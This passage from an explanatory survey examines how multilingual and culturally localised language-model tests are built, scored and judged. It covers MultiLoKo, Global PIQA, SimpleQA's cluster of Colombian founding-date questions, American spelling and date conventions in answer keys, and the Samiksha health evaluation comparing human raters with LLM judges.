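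Asking the same questions in English didn't improve scores for most languages, which suggests that reading the local language wasn't the models' main difficulty. Hindi was an exception, with better scores in English. Bengali rose from 26th to 4th among the languages when its questions were in English, which also suggests that the models had trouble with Bengali itself.

Some of the differences came from the scoring, which accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed one. Hupkes and Bogoychev's scoring program at first failed to remove Urdu punctuation, which lowered the Urdu scores of GPT-4o and Gemini. In Japanese, models ended their answers with the polite verb *desu*, which the program had to remove. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because it wrote out its reasoning instead of giving only the answer, and the team left it out of the comparisons between languages.

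None of these models is current, and newer ones may be better at transferring knowledge between languages. The design doesn't depend on the models, so rerunning it on current ones would be more useful than quoting the old averages.

### Agreement with the people who use the systems

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with tests in languages other than English. About 61% of the tests use untranslated text, so translation is less common across the field than among its best-known tests. The review also reports that localised tests match local people's preferences among systems more closely than translated tests do, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.47.

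Each of those two numbers comes from a single test, not from all 2,000. The 0.68 is for CMMLU, a localised set of questions from real Chinese exams. Wu and colleagues ranked 30 models by their CMMLU scores and compared that order with the models' ranking by visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The 0.47 is for a machine translation into Chinese of MMLU, an English set of exam questions on many subjects. Global MMLU, which includes human translations of the same questions, had a similar correlation, 0.49.

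With only 30 models, the 95% confidence interval around CMMLU's 0.68 runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.84. The tests ranked the same models, which makes the comparison a little more reliable than that range suggests, but one local test in one language isn't enough to show that local tests generally match the votes better. Two translated tests, the Chinese version of ARC (0.82) and the maths test MGSM (0.86), agreed with the votes better than CMMLU did. Wu and colleagues think that reasoning questions lose less in translation than questions that depend on language or culture.

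That explanation is plausible, but it means a test's subject can matter more than who wrote it. A model may also win votes because it is generally more capable, so a maths test could predict votes well without containing anything a Chinese speaker would need help with. Wu and colleagues found that 30% to 45% of people's requests in each of six languages were writing tasks, which neither exams nor maths problems cover.

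### Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of everyday common sense in 141 language varieties, made by more than 350 contributors from over 65 countries. Its local part has 100 questions in each of 136 varieties, on subjects such as food, household objects and customs. Each question has one right and one wrong answer. A second part has 103 questions with four possible answers each, which the organisers wrote in English and had translated into 131 varieties.

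The contributors were mostly language technology researchers who speak the language, and they received co-authorship instead of pay. One group spent a month adapting sentences they heard from family and friends, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents, but a researcher still decided what made a good question. The organisers then dropped questions that looked too easy in English translation and favoured culturally specific ones when they cut each set to 100. The local part therefore resembles a collection of things researchers thought outsiders might not know more than a sample of what speakers ask.

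Of the 146 contributing groups, 16 had a model draft some questions first. Two of those groups reported how much of the drafts they kept (15% and 22%). The Tamil group tried several models and found the drafts "consistently inadequate". A model can easily suggest topics, but in these cases the speakers still had to do most of the work.

The translated part shows that even questions that seem free of culture can be hard to translate. The organisers dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar from every variety because at least 25 of them use the same verb for both. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east or west, so its version leaves out two more questions. The Urhobo translator had to borrow words for blue and yellow because the language has colour words only for red, white and black. A system may fail one of these questions because it has trouble with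 a borrowed word that Urhobo speakers seldom use.

In 2026 results from a test that includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, several closed models average over 90% across all languages, but scores differ widely from one language to another. On the translated questions, even the best closed model scores 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model in the comparison, averages 88% in European languages and 61% in sub-Saharan African languages.

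The two parts can't be compared directly, because guessing earns 25% with four options and 50% with two. A standard correction subtracts the score expected from guessing and divides by the most that a system could gain above it:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance).

The table applies this to the best score that any model achieved in six languages.

| Language | Translated questions | Local questions | Translated, corrected | Local, corrected |
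|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% | 11% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 55% | 78% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |

In Ekpeye, the correction removes much of the apparent advantage on local questions. In Lingala and Malagasy, it makes the drop on local questions much larger. A model that answers 92% of the translated Lingala questions correctly can evidently read Lingala, so *Global PIQA* attributes the drop to weaker cultural knowledge. In Isoko, scores are higher on the local questions than on the translated ones. It would be odd for a model to know Isoko customs better than it knows how ordinary objects behave, so either the local questions are easier or the translated ones are awkward to read.

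### Who wrote the questions in six other tests

The Global MMLU project translated the original MMLU questions and also examined where they had come from. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of those that required geographical knowledge were about North America or Europe. A perfect translation into Yorùbá would keep both proportions.

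INCLUDE uses questions that examiners wrote for people. Hupkes and Bogoychev list its sources as school and university exams, professional certificates and regional licences. These questions cover local rules that an English set would probably miss. But examiners want to test what a candidate knows, so they normally try to make the question clear to everyone. Someone asking for advice about a licence, by contrast, may not know the official terms.

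CulturalBench, which covers 45 regions, describes its method as "Human-AI Red-Teaming". In red-teaming, people deliberately look for a system's weaknesses. This works well for finding out what models don't know about a place, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they fail there, because easy questions are less likely to make it into the test.

BLEnD also tests knowledge of particular cultures. *Global PIQA* cites BLEnD and Global MMLU as examples of tests that still rely heavily on translation or cover relatively few languages. CVQA asks 10,000 questions in 31 languages about pictures from 30 countries. A photograph can show a dish that would be hard to describe, but a system may understand the question and still fail because it does not recognise the dish.

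Some national tests separate language from local knowledge more clearly. PLCC has 600 manually written questions about Poland and Polish, divided into six categories that include history, grammar and vocabulary. According to Vintar and colleagues, even the largest models did only moderately well on grammar and vocabulary in 2025. A weak vocabulary score is better evidence that a model has trouble with people's requests than a weak history score is.

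### Unequal difficulty

When each language has its own questions, a lower score in one language may only mean that its questions were harder. Difficulty seems to have varied between languages in MultiLoKo. Tagalog had the second-highest average of the 31 languages, although languages with far more text online usually did better. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions were simpler. In a pilot, writers in some languages produced mostly questions that required numerical reasoning, so the team limited those to 10%.

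Hupkes and Bogoychev test whether differences in question difficulty explain the ranking of languages by translating the local questions into English. If Tagalog scores well only because its questions are easy, those questions should be easy in English too. The languages ranked similarly after translation, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two rankings. This suggests that much of the ranking comes from the questions and from what models know about each place, and less from how well they handle each language. Hupkes and Bogoychev acknowledge that the test can't fully isolate difficulty, because a model may know a fact in Tagalog but be unable to recall it in English.

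*Global PIQA* acknowledges that its local questions vary substantially in difficulty, and offers the translated part for direct comparisons. That is reasonable for languages that the questions fit well, but less convincing for Ekpeye, where heavy rewriting may have changed how difficult the questions are. Ekpeye speakers had to change an average of 274 characters per question to correct the machine translation, compared with 25 across all languages.

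A more direct check would be to have people in each community answer the questions from memory. If 95% of Tagalog speakers could answer their questions and only 70% of Khmer speakers could answer theirs, a difference between the models' scores in the two languages would be much less surprising. MultiLoKo had two more people answer every question, but they could see the source text, and the team dropped any question where their answers disagreed with the question writer's. This checked that the questions were clear but didn't measure how hard they were.

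### Misreading a question and not knowing the answer

A wrong answer about a local custom may only mean that the system lacked the fact. Afolabi and colleagues checked for this by asking the same question in English. But in the MultiLoKo results, models often answered a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, so a wrong answer in English doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact.

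A better test would supply the fact that the question asks for. MultiLoKo already has most of the material, because every local question comes with the paragraph it was based on. Hupkes and Bogoychev suggest turning the set into a reading test and comparing the results with the original version, but they haven't done so. If a model answered a Bengali question correctly only when it had the paragraph, it was probably missing the knowledge when it failed without it.

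A test of understanding could give the system three tasks for each request, in separate conversations. For example, a person who needs more iron asks, "How to do this without non-veg?" In the first conversation, the system gets the person's situation and the question, and answers in its own words. In the second, it also gets a list of foods that shows how much iron each contains and whether it comes from an animal. In the third, it chooses between several statements of what the person wants, such as iron from food without meat or fish, or iron from food without vegetables.

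| Answers correctly unaided | Answers correctly with the facts | Picks the right meaning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | It lacked the knowledge |
| No | No | No | It misread the request |
| No | No | Yes | It had trouble reasoning or using the list |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It understood and knew the answer |

For this to work, the list has to contain a plausible wrong answer for each likely misreading. It has to include liver as well as lentils, for example, so that a system that misreads "without non-veg" can recommend the wrong food. Otherwise a system could find the expected answer without understanding the question, as it could with the question about Sigurjón Nordal. The facts should also be in a language and style that the system is known to read well, so that only its understanding of the request is in doubt.

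The third task is the weakest of the three because seeing the right meaning among the options may help a system understand a request it had misread. A correct choice shows that the system can reach that meaning, but it may not have done so without the options. The wrong options also need to be believable. People who use the expression can base these on misunderstandings they have met, whereas a researcher from elsewhere might not realise that anyone could take "veg" to mean only vegetables.

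This format would probably reveal few misreadings with MultiLoKo's existing questions, because reviewers removed those that were unclear or depended on missing context. It is better suited to requests that keep some of their original vagueness, like many in Samiksha. Each request would take more work than an ordinary test question, since someone has to establish what its author meant and write the facts and the wrong meanings. A few hundred requests would be enough to detect a large gap in understanding, but not to rank 31 languages.

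## Who the authors are and how one group's habits enter a test

Whoever writes a test question chooses its subject, its wording and usually the answer that counts as correct. Each of these choices can let one person's or group's habits affect a system's score. Questions about baseball favour a system that has learned about baseball. A date written as 04/05/2025 favours a system that reads the day and month in the writer's order, and a system that writes "colour" may lose a mark if the answer key has "color".

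### One contributor and 117 questions about Colombia

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of single facts, has 4,326 questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, call the people who wrote them "AI trainers" and give no details of their age, nationality or education. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, searched all the questions and found 128 about Colombia. Of these, 117 ask for the founding date of a municipality, such as Sonsón in Antioquia, and Zahra and colleagues trace them to a single contributor. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which presents Google's corrected version of the test, had already attributed the original's narrow range of sources to "substantial human rater biases".

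Counting countries does not reveal this problem. Zahra and colleagues found 362 questions, or 8.4% of the test, that refer to the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Without the Colombian questions, 234 remain, or 5.4%.

The cluster has little effect on the headline score. If a system scores *S* on the whole test and *c* on the 117 founding dates, its score without them is

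(4,326*S* − 117*c*) / 4,209.

Removing the founding-date questions would move a system's overall score from 40% to 40.8% if it knew a tenth of the dates, and to 39.2% if it knew seven-tenths. But these questions make up almost a third of those on the Global South, so they could badly distort results broken down by region. Suppose two systems each answer 40% of the other 245 Global South questions correctly. If one knows a tenth of the founding dates and the other knows seven-tenths, they would score 30% and 50% on the Global South. This apparent 20-point difference in knowledge of the Global South would come entirely from the municipal records of one country.

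The rules for contributors may explain why one person wrote so many of these questions. Each question needed a single answer that would never change and a web page to support it, and at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models had to be wrong. The founding date of a small town easily meets these conditions, and a contributor whose first question succeeds can write another by changing the town. Zahra and colleagues describe the contributor as preoccupied with Colombian founding dates, but someone reusing a convenient template would write the same questions.

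These rules also limited everybody else. Wei and colleagues kept only questions with sources on at least two different websites, which excludes a village with only one page about it. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. Contributors from more countries would probably widen the range of subjects, but they would still have to write about things that websites already cover.

Country counts can mislead in other collections too. Nayeem and Rafiei identified the countries named in the captions and other text of five large image collections. The United States came first in four of them, but Iceland came first in the fifth, CC12M, with 10.2% of the captions that they could assign to a country. They suggest that repeated websites or clusters of similar content may have caused this. Iceland's rank is therefore weak evidence that CC12M covers Icelandic life better than American life.

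### American spelling, dates and units

Nayeem and Rafiei also searched 11 English text tests for signs of regional convention in spelling, dates, times and units of measurement. They counted the forms they considered American-centred, *A*, and the other valid forms, *O*, and calculated the American-centred share as

*A* / (*A* + *O*).

The share ranged from 62.4% in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

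These percentages describe only the forms that the search found, and many questions contain none. Spelling accounts for much of the imbalance in some tests. When spelling is excluded, American-centred forms are still in the majority in eight of the 11 tests.

| Test | Questions with any of these forms | American-centred share without spelling |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7.6% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K | 25.4% | 83.3% |
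| WinoGrande | 6.0% | 77.2% |
| DROP | 78.1% | 72.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.8% | 47.3% |
| MedQA | 65.9% | 44.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.7% | 22.5% |

TruthfulQA has the most lopsided result, but it comes from only about one question in 13. DROP's result is less lopsided but comes from a much larger share of the test.

The label "American-centred" also covers forms that are common elsewhere, such as times like 7 pm, which are ordinary in Britain and India, and miles, which appear on British road signs. Nayeem and Rafiei make clear that the label does not identify the authors either. The low share of American-centred forms in MedQA, for example, is probably due more to medicine's use of metric units than to the exam writers' nationality. An American form could come from the question's author, the text the author worked from, or an editor.

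Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to lightly edit the SimpleQA questions for grammar and punctuation. This is reasonable in a test of factual knowledge, but it would spoil a test of understanding. If a contributor in Lagos or Delhi used a local construction, ChatGPT might remove it as a mistake. The test could then contain only one kind of English even if its authors came from 50 countries.

Most of the forms in this audit are unlikely to cause misunderstandings, since any current chatbot can read both "color" and "colour". Numeric dates are more of a risk. Most Americans read 04/05/2025 as 5 April, and most British people read it as 4 May. Suppose American authors write 100 requests with ambiguous dates like this one, and a system always assumes the month comes first. It will read all 100 correctly. But if only 30% of its actual users put the month first, it will misread 70 of every 100 such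 dates, and the test won't detect this because none of its authors put the day first.

### Equivalent answers and the DROP experiment

Nayeem and Rafiei ran a small experiment in which they rewrote correct answers to questions in the reading test DROP. They began with 23 accepted answers that could be written another way. They dropped 11 because the original didn't get full marks from the scorer, usually a sign that it was only part of an accepted answer. This left 12 pairs of original and rewritten answers, from 11 questions. In six pairs they changed the spelling to another regional form, and in the other six they changed the order of a date, as in "April 21, 2025" and "21 April 2025".

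DROP's exact-match scorer accepted all 12 original answers but only four of the changed ones, so the score fell from 100% to 33.3%. Because there were only 12 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that fall is wide, from 36 to 92 percentage points.

The experiment involved no AI system. In a real test, the damage depends on how often a system writes a correct answer in a form that the key lacks. If a system has the right answer to 80% of the questions, writes a tenth of those answers in another form, and loses the mark for two-thirds of that tenth, its score falls by

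80 × 0.10 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3 points.

The loss is probably smaller on DROP itself, because systems can copy names and dates from the passage. It could be larger for a company that has set its chatbot to write British English.

The choice of scorer also matters. DROP has a second score that gives partial credit for words an answer shares with the accepted one. Answers with reordered dates kept full marks on this score because they contain the same words, while answers with changed spellings lost 46 points on average. For TruthfulQA, Nayeem and Rafiei tested 33 pairs with a scorer that checks whether an answer is more similar to the correct or incorrect references. On two of its similarity measures, 97% of the answers passed both before and after the change.

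SimpleQA's LLM judge would probably accept most changes of format too. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its decisions and disagreed with two. But even a perfect judge can't make up for errors in the answer key. Wei and colleagues also checked 1,000 of the questions and estimated that about 3% of the test had faults, including questions on which reputable websites disagree. For instance, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A system that gives the date from the site the answer key doesn't follow would be marked wrong even if it understood the question.

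### What test makers report about authors

Readers could look for problems like these more easily if they knew who had written a test, but most test makers provide little information. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, reviewed the papers behind 30 popular question-answering tests. In 29 cases, people had written questions, supplied answers or labelled the material. Seventeen of those 29 papers gave no demographic information, and none gave anyone's age, gender or ethnicity. Four mentioned where people came from or were recruited, which was always the United States, Canada or North America in general.

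Half of the tests used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half of the papers gave no criteria for choosing people, and some teams used colleagues or co-authors because they were available. All but one of the tests were entirely in English, though only 12 of the 30 papers stated the language.

Kraft and colleagues also examined the people and places that appear in 20 of the tests. In CommonsenseQA, for example, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", while 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". One of the 179 reads, "He was working hard on his sculpture, what was he practicing?" The sculptor's sex doesn't affect the answer, so the writer's habit is a likely reason for the choice of "he".

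In other tests, the source material may be the cause. DROP, in which Kraft and colleagues found a large gender gap, includes many summaries of American football games. Even women writing questions about those passages would have mostly men to ask about. Kraft and colleagues suggest that a lack of diversity among test makers may contribute to the imbalances they found, but they couldn't test this statistically because so few papers describe the people involved.

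A reader with full details about the authors would still be unsure whether they were the right people to ask, unless the test makers also named a target population. All 16 resources that Nayeem and Rafiei audited mention intended users or a setting, but none gives information about them in a form that a reader could inspect and apply, such as a data field or a protocol. Failing to define whom a score should apply to is less surprising for the five image collections, which developers use largely as training data, than for the other 11 resources, which are tests and include some of the best known.

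### Doubtful claims about English

The most solid finding in *Whose Facts Count?* is the Colombian cluster. Zahra and colleagues also claim that every SimpleQA question requires checking against English-language archives. They scored each question from 0 to 2 on six signs of cultural narrowness, one of which was evidence. On that sign, 0 means that sources in several languages could settle the question, 1 means "Primarily English; alternatives exist", and 2 means that only English archives could settle it. All 4,326 questions scored 1, which contradicts the claim. The Colombian questions also contradict it, because their sources include 72 links to Spanish Wikipedia.

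The uniform score looks more like a default than a measurement. A program did the first round of scoring, and all 600 Arena prompts in the same study also scored 1, including the 142 that were not in English. A request for a poem or code also has no archive to check.

Two people also scored 52 SimpleQA questions by hand. After discussing their disagreements, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.566 on evidence, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. Alpha is undefined when every score is identical, so at least one of them must have given some questions a score other than 1. On two of the other signs, the treatment of the Global South and a focus on individuals, alpha was negative, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance.

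The evidence score, the least convincing component, also accounts for nearly all of the difference in the study's main comparison. Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral traditions and community knowledge. These averaged 0.64 for cultural narrowness, against 1.78 for SimpleQA. All 50 scored 0 for evidence, while every SimpleQA question scored 1. Without the evidence score, the averages are 0.64 and 0.78.

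They found that 76.3% of their 600 Chatbot Arena conversations were in English, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. They attribute the second figure to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The conversations come from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a collection gathered between April and August 2023. Nearly half of that collection consists of chats with Vicuna-13B, an early open model. It also includes conversations in which a visitor talked to one model without comparing it with another, and it contains no votes. The 76.3% figure therefore describes what people typed on the site in 2023, rather than the votes behind the ranking.

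The figure is well supported as a description of the site at that time. *WildChat* (2024) puts the English share of the full collection at 78%. Chiang and colleagues reported 77% for the conversations behind about 240,000 votes, which they collected between April 2023 and January 2024. The figure may not apply to the site today. LMArena (2025) has since released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, which would have been a better basis for an audit published in 2026. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that newer data would be preferable.

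The comparison with internet users is less reliable than the figure itself, because it compares the language of prompts with the languages of people. Someone who speaks Hindi at home and types to chatbots in English adds to Arena's English share but may count as a Hindi speaker in the estimate. Zahra and colleagues conclude that Arena ranks systems by what English-speaking early adopters prefer. The data supports the more modest conclusion that people mostly wrote to the site in English, some of them probably in a second or third language.

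### Volunteers, panels and paid workers

Arena's visitors chose what to write, but the site still attracted a particular kind of person. It was free and required no registration, so a visitor mainly needed an internet connection, spare time and a reason to compare chatbots. Zheng and colleagues kept people interested by regularly publishing the rankings. When they sorted 100,000 of the English conversations into 20 topic groups, coding and software was the most common. People who wanted help with an everyday task, such as understanding a tenancy agreement, were presumably less likely to seek out a site that ranked chatbots.

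A few heavy users can also distort an open collection, much as one contributor distorted SimpleQA. Two of the 20 groups contained many near-identical prompts, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted them in batches. The million conversations came from about 210,000 internet addresses, and each conversation counts once. A person who submits 1,000 prompts therefore influences the range of topics as much as 1,000 people who submit one each.

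Even questions that people asked for their own purposes can have a narrow geographic range. The yes-or-no questions in BoolQ began as Google searches, but Kraft and colleagues found that the United States accounted for 56% of the locations they identified in the set.

The organisation that runs a site can change who takes part. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a model-comparison site that the French government set up to collect French prompts and votes. The site has gathered over 600,000 prompts, and about 89% of its material is in French. A public body can evidently correct a shortage of one language without writing any questions. But the site's visitors are still volunteers, and French speakers who have little time or rarely go online are no more likely to visit a French government site than an American site.

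Paying people brings in some who would never test a chatbot for fun. It also favours people who can find the work, read the instructions and fit the tasks into their day. Even PRISM, with participants from 75 countries, recruited them through an online panel. Small differences in who joins can change a panel considerably. Suppose graduates make up 30% of a country's adults, and 10 in every 1,000 of them join a panel, compared with two in every 1,000 other adults. Graduates' share of the panel is then

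(0.30 × 10) / (0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 2) = 68%.

A research team can correct that imbalance by setting a quota for graduates, but quotas don't make the people in each group typical of it. A 70-year-old who does paid tasks online is probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. If such people also write prompts that chatbots understand more easily, a test could include the right number of older people and still underestimate how often chatbots misunderstand them.

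Recruiting directly from a community avoids only some of these problems. Samiksha's authors were data workers who could draft dozens of queries in writing, and most of the people who wrote *Global PIQA* were language technology researchers. Both groups speak the languages being tested, but they probably find it easier to write a clear request than many of their neighbours do. People who can't read or write well, or who would rather send a voice message, are likely to be missing from all of these collections.

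Crowdworkers also wrote many of the questions in the standard tests that Kraft and colleagues reviewed, and some of the same people could have written freely for a participatory test. In such cases, the two kinds of test differ mainly in the instructions given to workers, since someone who must write a hard question with one indisputable answer will write something very different from someone who can ask about anything.

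### What authors' backgrounds cannot prove

A test can be invalid even when its authors closely match its target population. The contributor who wrote the 117 Colombian questions may be Colombian, and a table of demographics would then show an author from the Global South, but the questions would still cover only founding dates. The answer key may also be wrong, or an editor or program may have changed the authors' wording.

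Authors from outside a group can sometimes write a good test for it. An American can look up how dates work in Britain and check whether a system reads 04/05/2025 correctly for a British user, because the convention is simple and public. An author's background matters more for a request such as "How to do this without non-veg?", which is much harder to invent without having heard people talk that way. It is harder still to know what those people would leave unsaid.

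An experiment could measure how much the authors' backgrounds affect a test. Researchers could give authors from two groups the same instructions, pay and source texts, and ask two similar sets of authors to choose their own subjects. If the groups' questions differed only when the authors chose their subjects, the difference would come from that choice. If the questions also differed when everyone used the same texts, wording or the choice of accepted answers would be a more likely cause. None of the audits above could make this comparison, because they started with finished tests.

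Test makers could also publish an anonymous contributor number with each question. Anyone could then remove each contributor's questions in turn and recalculate the overall and regional scores. This check would have exposed the Colombian cluster without revealing anything about the person who wrote it.

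## Who judges whether a request was understood

The judge of a chatbot's answer may be the person who wrote the request, somebody else, or another language model. Each has different information about the request, so they can reach different verdicts on the same answer.

### One request and three judges

*The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, a blog post by the Collective Intelligence Project, one of the organisations behind Samiksha, gives the example of a woman in India who writes to a chatbot in a mixture of Hindi and English. She says her husband sometimes hits her and she doesn't want to send him to jail, and asks if she can do anything for her safety. The chatbot replies in English, citing Section 4 of India's 2005 domestic violence law and advising her to complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate.

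Her request has at least two reasonable readings, and the post offers a better answer for each. She may want practical help, such as somebody to talk to, without going to court. The answer for that reading gives the number of a women's helpline. Or she may welcome legal protection as long as her husband stays out of prison. The answer for that reading explains that a court can order him not to harm her without jailing him.

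The woman knows which of these she meant. If she wanted to avoid the courts, the reply missed the point, and nobody else can overrule her on that. But she probably can't check the law. The post calls the reply technically correct, which is almost true. Section 4 covers reports to a protection officer, but applications to a magistrate come under Section 12. That mistake is fairly harmless, but a wrong dose of medicine in an equally confident reply would be more serious, and people usually ask about a dose because they don't know it.

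A lawyer in Delhi could quickly correct the section number, but would have to guess what the woman wanted. The lawyer may think first of a protection order and rate the reply highly because it could lead to one. A helpline counsellor might assume she wanted to talk to someone and mark the same reply as a failure, and a third outsider would also be guessing.

An LLM judge also has to guess the intended meaning, although it may have more legal information than the counsellor. The judge may also share the mistakes of the system it is judging. If both models have learned to associate violent husbands with legal remedies, the judge will rate a legal reply as relevant and miss the misreading. Collecting more ratings from the judge won't solve this, because it will repeat the mistake, whereas different people's wrong guesses partly cancel out. It helps to give the judge the intended meaning, as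 FABLE does with its clean translations.

### The people who rated Samiksha's answers

Hamna and colleagues ran Samiksha between June and August 2025, and had people and LLM judges rate the same answers. They first asked the five health organisations that supplied its themes what a good answer looks like. Four of these organisations already ran chatbots.

The organisations didn't always agree. One favoured reassuring answers, even slightly misleading ones, if they also directed people to a nearby clinic. Another wanted complete facts with references. Several representatives stressed that they couldn't speak for users. They also said that people rarely give all the relevant information at first, so a chatbot should ask questions before it answers. Samiksha tests a single reply to each query, and none of its rating criteria specifically rewards a model for asking questions.

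The 15 data workers wrote 810 queries on eight health topics and a catch-all category, with equal numbers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The writers were between 19 and 36 years old, 11 were women, 14 had studied at university, and all used chatbots regularly. Hamna and colleagues describe them as representative end users, but they are much more representative of young, educated chatbot users than of Indian patients in general. A 65-year-old with diabetes who has never used a chatbot might expect something different from an answer.

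The queries were also clearer than many real ones. Project coordinators asked the writers to include enough context, and the team left out 260 queries from the logs of a working health chatbot, which the workers had translated from English into the three languages. Many of these came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense on their own. One was about how to take "the shadow pill", and the workers found it hard to preserve the meaning without specialist knowledge. The phrase is probably a literal translation of Chhaya, a contraceptive that India's government distributes, whose name means "shadow" in Hindi. An outside judge who didn't know the brand could not tell from an answer whether the system had understood the question.

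Three models answered the queries: Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. All three had the same instructions and word limit. Twenty-three native speakers then rated the answers by asking four questions:

- Is the language clear, grammatical and easy to understand?
- Does the answer directly address the question and provide useful information?
- Going by general knowledge, does the information seem trustworthy and correct?
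- Is there enough detail, without wordiness or repetition?

Raters chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each and explained their choice in a voice note. They also chose the answer they personally preferred from each pair, or "not sure".

Twelve of the 23 raters had also written queries, but Hamna and colleagues don't report whether anyone rated answers to their own. A rough estimate is possible if writers and raters were spread evenly over the languages and the work was handed out at random. Four-fifths of the queries then had an author among the raters, and each language had between seven and eight raters, so authors would have judged their own queries in about

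12/15 × 3/23 ≈ 10%

of cases. Most of Samiksha's human ratings therefore probably came from people who shared the author's language but had to infer what the author meant.

These raters were also not medical experts. In feedback surveys, they said accuracy was hard to judge, even as a general impression, and they felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. They therefore had only part of the advantage of a request's author, who knows what it was meant to ask, and of an expert, who knows the facts.

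### LLM judges compared with people

GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also judged the answers. By average rating, people and the LLM judges ranked the three models in broadly the same order, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. In the paired comparisons, people and both LLMs again put Llama last, but people preferred Qwen3 to Sarvam-M in all three languages, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M preferred Qwen3's answers to its own, so there is no sign in these comparisons that it favoured itself.

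The agreement was much weaker on individual answers. Across all four criteria, each LLM judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.13 with people's scores, compared with 0.40 between the two LLM judges. On accuracy, the correlation with people was 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Sarvam-M. On helpfulness and relevance, the criterion closest to understanding, it was 0.09 and 0.02, so the LLM judges' scores gave almost no indication of how people would rate the same answer.

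Part of the reason is that the LLM judges gave nearly everything high marks. Hamna and colleagues measured the spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was about 0.06 for the LLM judges and 0.27 for people. The paper calls the LLM scores stable, but the coefficient measures how much scores vary from one answer to another, not whether a judge would give the same answer the same score twice. A judge that always chose "yes" would be useless even though its scores wouldn't vary.

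Scores bunched near the top also limit how high a correlation can go. If people say "yes" to 70 of 100 answers and an LLM judge says "yes" to 97, the correlation can be at most 0.27, even when people also reject all three answers that the judge rejects. Ordinary disagreement between people lowers it further. If two people's ratings of the same answers had a correlation of 0.3, a judge that matched average opinion perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.55 with any one person. The results of 0.02 to 0.16 are low even allowing for these limits, but they don't mean that the judges were wrong about nearly every answer.

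People penalised missing information, subtle factual errors and weaknesses in the language that the LLM judges tended to overlook. This can make an understanding gap look smaller than it is, even if a judge overlooks the same share of failures in each group. If a system fails 10% of one group's requests and 25% of another's, and the judge overlooks four-fifths of the failures in each, the measured failure rates will be 2% and 5%. The measured gap will be three percentage points instead of 15.

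GPT-4o is an old model, and a current judge might do better. Hamna and colleagues suggest a mixed system in which LLM judges rank large numbers of answers and people check the most important or risky ones. This is sensible because human ratings are expensive, but people would also need to check a random sample of the top-rated answers to find failures the LLM judges missed.

Samiksha has since grown. The Collective Intelligence Project reports more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and six domains, with over 100,000 manual evaluations. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues describe over 23,000 data points in 11 languages and four domains. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, domain experts reviewed a sample of the community ratings and found that they matched expert judgement, although it gives no figures. Such a review checks medical or legal facts well, but the experts still have to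 guess what an author meant, as the Delhi lawyer would.

### How well demographics predict a rating

Older or less educated raters might have judged Samiksha's answers differently. Researchers have studied such differences by having many people rate the same texts and recording each rater's background. In POPQUORN, from Pei and Jurgens (2023), 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments and 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 emails. Ratings varied somewhat with background. DICES, from Aroyo and colleagues (2023), applies this method to AI systems. In one part, DICES-350, more than 100 people judged whether 350 conversations with a chatbot were safe.

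In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues combined these two collections with two others, which contain ratings of how intimate or how positive a text is. The combined set has 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained versions of a model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating. One version had only the text. The others also had the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the rater's ID number, or both.

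For raters in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For raters not in the training data, demographics barely helped.

Demographics improved predictions mainly for people with a unique combination of traits, with no consistent gain for people with common ones. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Black man aged 35 to 39 with a high-school education or less. The model had apparently used a rare combination as another way to identify one person, and learned how that person rates texts.

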